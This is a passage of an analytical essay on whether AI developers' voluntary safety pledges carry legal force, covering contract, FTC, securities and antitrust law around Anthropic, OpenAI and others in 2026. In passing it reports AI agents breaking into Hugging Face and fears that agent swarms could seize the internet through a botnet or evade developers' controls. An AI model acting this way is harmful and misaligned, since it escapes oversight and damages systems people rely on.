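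A statement without dates may also lead to one with dates. The six companies in the White House accord signed a text without dates in September, and all six accepted dates in December. Diplomats have used this sequence before. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer in general terms but required no cuts in the chemicals that were destroying it. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with specific reductions and a schedule. A country or company that has publicly accepted an aim finds it more awkward to withdraw when others propose a date. The danger is that signatories get credit for the first text and never agree on a second. Without the December meeting, that would have been a reasonable description of the accord.

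Drafters can write a short common text and let each company attach its own promises. Readers would then see at once which companies had offered a date.

### When a voluntary commitment has legal force

None of the four texts is likely to be a contract. Under US law, a contract generally needs reasonably definite terms, an intention to be bound, and an exchange in which each side gives or promises something. The accord is weak on all three. A judge would find it hard to measure whether controls are "robust". Trump's phrase "morally binding" and Johnson's word "voluntary" both suggest that nobody meant to create a legal duty. In the parts of the text that reporters quoted, the government offers the companies nothing in return.

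Under a CFIUS agreement, a company accepts conditions in exchange for approval of a foreign investment, and the government can punish a breach. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as the former official explained in Homeland Security News Wire. By contrast, the six companies didn't need Trump's approval to continue their business, so he had much less to bargain with.

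The companies made promises to each other, and an exchange of promises can form a contract. But it is hard to imagine Meta suing Google for failing to hire a safety auditor, or proving that it suffered a loss as a result. A member of the public would have an even weaker claim because they aren't a party to the text. US courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. A hospital that kept its old encryption because a supplier had promised to replace it by a certain date might have an argument. It would be much harder to claim reliance on a statement of belief about what every company should do.

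The Paris call can't be a treaty between its company and government signatories, because companies can't make treaties. The governments could have agreed on binding terms among themselves, but they issued a non-binding declaration.

A company that breaks a promise may also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

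The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke voluntary promises about privacy. American firms could choose whether to join the "Safe Harbor" programme, under which they declared that they followed European data-protection principles. But their claims of membership had to be true, and the FTC brought cases against firms that still claimed to belong after their certification had lapsed. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting a formal order. After the FTC found that it had violated the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. A first offence often leads only to an order, with heavy fines if the company breaks it.

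An AI company would be most exposed to FTC action if it made a false statement of fact. If it announced in January 2027 that it had hired an independent auditor and it hadn't, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, assuming the claim mattered to customers. A missed deadline would be harder to build a case on. If OpenAI worked hard to migrate its systems by June 2027 but finished in September, it may not have misled anybody about its plans. The case would be stronger if internal documents showed that it never had a realistic plan, or if it told customers in July that the work was complete. The FTC would have very little basis for a case over a sentence that begins with "we believe each company should".

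Companies could reply that signing the accord was political speech, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this defence after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of making false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

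The White House accord might be open to the same argument. According to Republic World, its signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. In his post, Zuckerberg also wrote about giving people more confidence. A company that uses a safety promise to reassure customers has a harder time arguing that they ignored it.

The choice of verb can also decide a case brought by investors who say a company misled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaching the company's ethics code. The court considered the code inherently aspirational, so publishing it didn't amount to a statement that everyone was obeying it. A company's lawyers would use the same argument about "should" and "will aim to", but it would be harder to apply to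 a statement of fact such as "we have hired an auditor".

The FTC would also have to choose to act. On 30 September, the day after the accord, it disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reported that the investigation had been running for weeks and concerned how the companies had disclosed and contained a series of incidents involving AI agents. It began before the accord, so it wasn't an attempt to enforce it, but it does show that the agency was looking at what AI companies tell the public. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the White House lunch. He had also described the labs' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors, so he may not be eager to enforce their safety promises.

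A pledge can become law more directly if legislators copy it. In Seoul in 2024, companies volunteered to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The following year, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that had kept the Seoul pledge already had most of what the law required.

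The White House accord says that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". AI Central considered this sentence the accord's real value to the companies, because they would have written the rules in advance and could show that they already complied. Such regulatory capture is a serious risk if Congress copies the text as it stands. Congress could also keep the four layers but decide who counts as independent and what an auditor has to test, which would make the law considerably less comfortable for the six companies than the accord they signed.

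A pledge can gain legal force without legislation. A government department or a bank could write the accord's four layers into its contract with an AI supplier, which would then be bound to that customer to provide them. The FTC could include them in a settlement, as it did with privacy promises. If an AI system caused serious damage, the victims could cite the accord in court as evidence of what the industry regarded as reasonable care. The company would find this awkward to dispute, since its own chief executive had signed a statement calling these precautions "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

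## Publishing a proposal before the company has reviewed it

An executive who writes alone can skip the negotiation that goes into a joint text, and the proposal may still become close to a joint position if rivals agree with it quickly enough. This happened on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Amodei posted an essay on his own website calling for slower AI development and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported it the same day.

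### Who would normally read it first

At a large company, policy and technical staff would check a proposal's facts and ask whether it could work. Lawyers would look for promises the company might not keep and secrets it shouldn't reveal. Investor relations staff would compare the text with what the company has told shareholders. The board, or a board committee on safety, would decide on anything that changed the company's strategy or cost a great deal, and a parent company or other controlling body might want a say too. No law requires this process for an essay, and a chief executive can usually skip most of it.

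The people with the last word differ from one developer to the next.

| | Who can approve or stop a company position | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Group, the operating company | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors and can remove them |
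| Google DeepMind | Google's management, then Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of Alphabet's votes |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most unusual. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that the trust's shares have no economic value and exist only to let it elect directors. The founders vote through a single share that keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company issues. Ordinary shareholders have no real say in how the company is run, as the Los Angeles Times complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Amodei is one of the seven founders, so he belongs to the group that would be hardest to overrule.

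At OpenAI, the Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can hold back a model, so an essay promising to delay a release would directly concern its work. Hassabis had the longest chain of command above him, with Pichai, Alphabet's board and two controlling shareholders. It isn't clear whether any of these people or bodies normally sees a policy essay before it is published.

### What Amodei proposed and how his rivals replied

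Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they had done so.

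The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

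Only the first step contained a promise. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to it immediately. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings. Infobae called this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but pointed out that allowing outside observers does not itself amount to slowing down.

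The second step depended on the US government. Amodei wrote that officials wouldn't have to join the labs' discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Without the waiver, competition law might prevent those conversations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel rather than wait for legislation. For the third step, he suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

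Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* collected the replies. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed about pacing, said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis thought that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work.

Altman's reply is the only one that contains a promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither he nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, which seems correct. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is very different from slowing their improvement,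 which is what Amodei wanted.

A search found no account of who at Anthropic read the essay before Amodei posted it, or of any review behind the three replies. Companies rarely describe how they approve such publications, so the lack of an account isn't evidence that nobody reviewed them. The detail about badges and editorial control suggests that Amodei had at least talked to the colleagues who would have to make the arrangement work.

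### Why a same-day reply is awkward

A fast reply to a proposal carries less weight if it followed either little review or prior coordination. If Altman first read the essay that Saturday, OpenAI had only a few hours to consider opening its systems to outsiders. If he had read it earlier, two rivals had been in touch about a text on slowing down, and subscribers to their services have since filed a competition suit alleging an illegal deal. Prior coordination would also mean that the executives did not agree independently, so the support of four would count for little more than the support of one.

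A more innocent possibility is that the companies had already made up their minds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been talking about a standards body since July, and Hassabis had consulted his rivals before publishing his own plan. If OpenAI really had debated pacing for weeks, somebody only had to check that the essay matched what its leaders already thought. This explains Altman's general agreement well, but it explains the promise about evaluators only if that idea had come up too, because employee-like access raises security and customer privacy problems that a company can't settle in an afternoon.

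The same pattern appeared on Monday 30 November, when the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both renewed their calls for tighter rules. Grande (2026) reported that they did so separately.

An executive can avoid most of the problem by giving a personal reply first and the company's position later. On the first day, Altman could have written that he personally agreed and that OpenAI would announce its position on evaluators by a certain date. This would have been less exciting, but readers would not have had to wonder whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed the offer.

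### The bill that became public too soon

Anthropic had the opposite problem on 16 October, when Politico revealed a draft federal bill that the company was still working on and had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Labs could pay the independent evaluators who judged them, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.

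The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft fit that position only if it counted as strong.

Anthropic first defended the text. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on state law wasn't precise enough and would change, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The company would also reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

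Critics found these faults within hours. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted an expert, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He added that limited emergency powers might make sense to someone who feared a president would abuse them against a particular company. David Sacks attacked the draft for reaching too far, because he thought its definition of a frontier system would cover too many start-ups.

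In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino also said the bill reflected so little of the September essay because the essay's ideas were "so new" that his team was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Amodei may still have told his policy staff about the essay in advance. But five weeks after he had called for slowing frontier AI development, Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating a bill with no mechanism for doing so, and a congressional aide could reasonably have asked which text was the company's position.

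On 30 November, Amodei partly answered that in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The table compares the leaked draft with the five principles as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| | Leaked draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
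|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | A court order, for an imminent risk above the $1 billion or 50-person threshold | Authorities can stop release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable or safeguards don't match the model's abilities |
| Outside scrutiny | Registered evaluators make periodic assessments | Government or government-approved testers, plus independent evaluators with employee-like access |
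| State law | Overrides some of it | A federal minimum, with room for stricter state rules in many areas |
| Pace | Not covered | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next one |

The November version is stricter in every row. Outside criticism, the midterm elections and further work by Cimino's team may each have contributed. If Anthropic had posted the October text itself and labelled it a discussion draft, critics would have found the same faults, but they couldn't have complained that the company was pitching it quietly.

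### Whether the words count as the company's

Amodei published both essays on a personal website, but a sentence announcing what Anthropic is committing to goes beyond personal opinion. Outsiders can reasonably assume that a chief executive has the authority to decide which evaluators the company lets in. Infobae even reported that the first essay had appeared on Anthropic's site. Altman also made his promise in the first person plural. Musk's three words didn't commit his company to any action.

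The promises still aren't enforceable as contracts, since nobody gave Anthropic or OpenAI anything in exchange. But US courts generally admit statements by a company's authorised representatives as evidence against it, even if those statements don't bind the company. When a case depends on whether the company knew about a danger, an executive's warning can help to prove that it did, which is often the hardest part.

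On 12 November four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The article covers Amodei's warnings alongside the claims.

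Executives' warnings fit this kind of claim very well. Amodei had written that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that worse ones might be months away. The companies can answer that warning about a technology is not the same as admitting unlawful conduct. Amodei also told CBS News that the chance of something bad happening was very low if developers built AI the right way.

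A cautious lawyer reviewing the September essay would probably have wanted to cut the 6-to-12-month estimate and the admission about Anthropic, which are two of its most informative passages for the public. Legal review protects a company partly by removing what outsiders most need to know, and that is a drawback even when the lawyer is right.

### What directors must do with a warning

Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks and not to ignore clear warnings. Courts developed this duty from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Shareholders seldom win suits over it, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the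 board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety.

The board's duty covers the danger itself, so directors don't have to approve every essay about it. But once the chief executive has publicly predicted a catastrophe and mentioned incidents at his own company, no director can claim to have been unaware. A board that first learns of the matter from the published essay needs to catch up quickly, whereas one that discussed it beforehand will have minutes showing what it decided to do.

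A board that then chooses an expensive precaution has good legal protection. Courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision by directors with no conflict of interest. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Shareholders would find it hard to sue over a six-week delay in training a model.

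### Writing essays while selling shares

US law limits what a company can say when it is about to sell shares, so that buyers rely on the prospectus rather than publicity. Before the company publicly files its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, it generally may not offer the shares to the public. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that arouses interest in the company can count as one. After the filing, written offers must meet the legal requirements for a prospectus or follow special rules. If a company breaks these limits, buyers may be able to demand their money back.

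Anthropic's policy statements fell on both sides of the filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position in the share offering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft | Start of the public process |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | 44 days before the public filing |
| 18 October | Cimino's statement on the draft bill | 8 days before |
| 26 October | Anthropic files publicly | |
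| 19 November | Trading begins | 24 days after |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | 11 days after trading begins |

A company says little when it follows the narrowest rule. In its announcement of 1 June, for example, Anthropic (2026) stated that it had submitted a draft, that it had not set the number of shares or the price, and that the announcement was not an offer.

A separate rule protects most statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, provided that they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from circulating further during those 30 days. The September essay met the timing condition with two weeks to spare, but leaving an essay on a public website makes the circulation condition harder to meet. The better defence is that an appeal to slow down isn't an offer of shares. Even so, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,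 noted that Amodei was making the appeal while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Readers who learn that a company's products may soon be powerful enough to threaten the internet might well conclude that its shares are worth having.

In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just before the company's shares went on sale. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy shares back because of it.

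Companies often call this time the quiet period and cite it when they don't want to answer a question. Anthropic did so in late October, when the Los Angeles Times asked about its prospectus. The restrictions are aimed at selling shares, and a company can still talk to legislators about policy. They were therefore consistent with Cimino's discussing the draft bill at length only eight days before the filing.

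The second essay was riskier. For 25 days after a listing like Anthropic's, dealers have to make the prospectus available to buyers, and lawyers tend to advise companies to say little that isn't in it. The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reported that the shares had risen 17% on their first day and fallen 8.5% on the second. Eleven days into the 25-day period, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

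### Telling investors the truth, and all at once

Under the SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a listed company that gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts must also make it public. In September the rule applied to Alphabet and SpaceX, the parent of Musk's AI company, but not to Anthropic or OpenAI. By 30 November it also applied to Anthropic.

A public essay is fairer to investors than a private briefing, as long as they know where to look for it. After Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, posted viewing figures on his personal Facebook page in 2012, the SEC decided that companies could use social media for such news if they had told investors which accounts to follow. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a chief executive's blog.

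Sharing a draft is riskier. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi's account of the prospectus, so an Anthropic executive who shows Google a draft is giving information to a shareholder as well as a competitor. If the draft reveals that a model is delayed, Google could in theory trade on that information. Regulation FD makes an exception for recipients who have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, so the executive should get that agreement before sharing the draft.

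Policy writers may not notice which sentence will interest investors. In the November essay, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, as a security measure. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as a result. *Страх от загуба на контрол* relayed CNBC figures showing that Anthropic's own shares rose by 5%. An investor relations specialist would probably have spotted the remark about software.

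A company can also face a fraud claim if it misleads investors about something important in a prospectus or a blog post. Shareholders who sue over a post generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, while buyers who sue the company over a false prospectus don't.

Anthropic's texts of that autumn seem inconsistent only at first sight. The September essay said that "we must slow the pace", but it also said that pacing wouldn't halt training, and its only unconditional promise was to let the evaluators in. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that the draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and that the company released a new Opus model ten days after the essay. thezvi also concluded, from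 the preliminary prospectus that Anthropic made public in October, that the company would let the evaluators in but wouldn't slow down alone. An investor who compared the texts closely would not have been deceived, though many people who saw only the headlines were probably surprised by the new model.

The November announcement needed more care because it contained checkable facts. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had led to the delay. If internal records contradicted this, shareholders could use the statement as evidence in a lawsuit. The wording is so exact that a lawyer may well have worked on it. The date of Anthropic's decision, which isn't clear, could also matter, because a prospectus has to include important facts known when the shares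 go on sale. A company that decides on a major delay before then has to disclose it in the prospectus.

Claims that are more routine deserve the same attention. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing in the second essay that Anthropic had given up revenue "at many points" for the sake of its mission. From a private company this is just a boast, but the head of a publicly traded company should be ready to list the occasions.

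Companies can protect themselves by warning investors about their executives' opinions. Anthropic's prospectus did this, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relayed a Politico report. The prospectus said that executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators, and that the company might face investigations or lose government contracts. It also repeated some of Amodei's warnings in drier language. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that AI advances faster than Anthropic can make new models safe.

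In 2018, Elon Musk tweeted without company review that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to arrange for advance approval of any of his posts that might contain important information, and it had a lawyer review his drafts. A jury later found him not liable in a separate shareholder suit.

### Naming people who haven't agreed

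A proposal sounds more convincing if it names the organisations that would carry it out. In September, Amodei was careful to mention METR only as an example of an outside evaluator. If he had written, before METR agreed, that it would move into Anthropic's offices, METR would have had to either deny it publicly or accept the job on terms set by someone else. METR might also have had a claim for false endorsement, and investors could have complained if the arrangement mattered to them and didn't exist.

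Amodei's essay called the summer's attack on Hugging Face "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which doesn't say who attacked whom. Outlook India then described a joint project between the two companies, and The Indian Express an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Hugging Face could have quickly corrected the label if Amodei had sent it the paragraph before publishing.

Replies can create the same confusion. Hassabis's phrase "our proposal" could have meant Google DeepMind's own plan for a standards body or a joint plan with Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI had then denied any joint work, he would have had to explain what he meant by "our".

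### Publishing early or reviewing first

Publishing early saves time, which matters to anyone who thinks the danger is months away. It can also prompt others to make commitments. Altman publicly promised access for evaluators within hours of the September essay, and a longer private negotiation probably would not have produced that promise so soon. An idea is also harder to drop quietly once thousands of people have read it. Before publication, Anthropic's lawyers or bankers could have removed the evaluators' right to publish without the public knowing.

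Outside critics also find mistakes that insiders miss or would rather not mention. Within five days, Karpf asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself, a question internal reviewers are unlikely to raise with their own chief executive. Critics of the leaked bill got a promise of revisions within two days.

Review also has advantages. Specialists correct errors, and the people who would have to keep a promise can warn the company if they can't. An approved text has more authority, because rivals and officials who respond to it can rely on the company not to disown it soon afterwards.

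The right amount of review depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, each reviewer halves the remaining chance, and each review causes a delay that does 6 units of harm. If the error would do 100 units of harm, the first review reduces the expected harm from 20 units to 10, but the second would reduce it by only 5, so one review is enough. If the error would do 400 units of harm, the first three reviews reduce the expected harm by 40, 20 and 10 units, and a fourth would reduce it by only 5, so three reviews are worthwhile.

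These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an essay like Amodei's. Most of it is argument, which he can easily correct later, so one good reader may be enough. A promise in the company's name, a training schedule or a claim about a partner is much harder to take back. Sentences like these should get the longer review, even if that delays the rest of the essay, or be removed and published later.

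### An order of clearance

A company that wants both speed and some protection could clear a proposal in this order:

1. The author decides whether the text is a personal view, a draft for comment or a company position, and puts that at the top.
2. A colleague marks every promise, every new fact about the company and every mention of another organisation.
3. Technical and policy staff check the argument, while the managers who would have to keep each promise confirm that they can.
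4. Lawyers check the marked sentences, and decide whether rivals may see a draft and on what terms.
5. Investor relations staff look for anything that could move a share price and choose the time and place of publication.
6. Each organisation named as a partner approves its own passage in writing, or the author deletes it.
7. The board or its safety committee approves any promise that would change the company's strategy, and consults the controlling body where its rules require that.

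Steps 3 to 5 can run at the same time. An essay with no marked sentences can go straight from step 3 to publication, perhaps within a day. The board reviews the text last so that it approves the final wording, but its members should know early that a text is coming.

The label in the first step works only if the rest of the text is consistent with it. An executive who writes "these are my own views" can't then announce what the company will do, but can write "I think every developer should admit outside evaluators, and I will ask our board to do so", which makes clear that the board still has to agree. A listed company's duties also still apply, because an important fact is just as important in a personal essay.

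A draft for comment needs an address for replies, a closing date and a named person who will publish the revised version. US agencies similarly propose a rule, take comments and explain in the final version how they dealt with them. Anthropic could have published its October bill on these terms, with the clause on state law marked as unsettled. If a company calls a text a draft but never publishes a revision, it has in effect adopted the original, and critics are entitled to quote it as the company's position.

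## Staying within competition law

Six days after Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, four customers of their companies sued. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law that prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The suit may well fail, but anyone drafting a joint statement now has to consider how a plaintiff's lawyer would read it.

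Courts usually ask whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether that kind of agreement is always illegal. If it isn't, they ask whether it restrains trade unreasonably, as Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* explains. Customers who win can collect three times their losses, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

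### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when two or more independent firms act together. Anthropic can decide on its own to stop training models for as long as it likes. If it stops because OpenAI has agreed to stop too, Section 1 applies, even if nobody signed anything. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

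Courts can infer that commitment from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had already played at his own, and to keep those films out of double bills. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed it, but the Court still found an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if they all took part. An essay on a public website also reaches every rival at once, and Amodei's plan needed most of them to take part.

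Parallel behaviour alone does not establish an agreement between companies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories, and the US Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company had its own good reasons to do so. Since then, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents. Lawyers call these facts "plus factors", and they include private meetings, a shared motive, and conduct that would make no business sense for a company unless its rivals did the same.

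A developer is unlikely to slow down unless its rivals do too, and the developers have said so themselves. "Pacing the Frontier" says that competitive pressure prevents anyone from slowing alone. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If several developers slowed down in the same month, a plaintiff could quote both texts to argue that the developers had not decided independently.

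Companies can be accused of conspiring even when they speak in public, though they sometimes assume otherwise. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would prefer not to go first, because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, had no such fee. Delta introduced one about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge let the case go ahead. The airlines eventually won because Delta had its own reasons for the fee, but an appeal court didn't confirm the ruling until 2018.

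The Federal Trade Commission can act against an offer to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, explained in detail on a conference call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's offer in June was also conditional on others doing the same. But it contained no dates, quantities or customers, and Anthropic made it in an essay about public policy, so a similar case against the company would be much weaker.

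### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Some agreements between rivals are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements to divide up customers or limit output the same way, because they have learned from experience that such agreements almost never help consumers.

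Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. The Supreme Court set out the modern procedure in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). Suppose three developers agree to run a common biosecurity test and to release no model that fails it. Customers who sue would first have to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by keeping useful models off the market. The developers could answer that hospitals and banks buy more AI when they can trust the test. The customers would then win if they showed that a less restrictive arrangement, such as publishing the scores and letting each developer decide what to release, would have produced the same trust.

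Defendants therefore have a lot to gain from getting an agreement into the second group. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The same worry about safety could lead to either promise. The firm thinks no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restriction of output, meaning one that isn't part of any legitimate joint project.

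The classification is open to some argument. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), US universities had limited how many of their football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court said that it would normally condemn such a limit outright, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its teams. The universities still lost. AI developers could say that a common safety test also needs cooperation. That is a good argument for the test but a weaker one for a slowdown, since each developer can train and sell models without the others' help.

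### Whether danger is a defence

The most difficult precedent for a slowdown is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from competing on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public, a reasonable concern for structures such as bridges. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

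The September plaintiffs borrow this reasoning almost word for word. In their complaint, quoted by CBS News, they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

A developer could argue that the engineers' case was different. A badly designed bridge mostly harms the people who use it, and the client can sue, whereas a model that escaped its developer's control could harm millions of people who had never bought anything from the company. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause if a failed safety test triggered it and outsiders monitored it, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people outside any transaction. But the engineers had also argued that the public was in danger, and the Court said in 1978 that Congress, not judges, would have to make exceptions.

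A more promising defence accepts that competition is good and argues that the agreement improves it. Most buyers can't tell whether one model is safer than another. If developers publish results on the same tests, buyers can compare them, and developers have to compete on safety as well as ability. The 1978 decision left room for professional rules that help a market work in this way, but it doesn't help a company whose real argument is that buyers would be better off if every company sold them less.

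### Asking the government together

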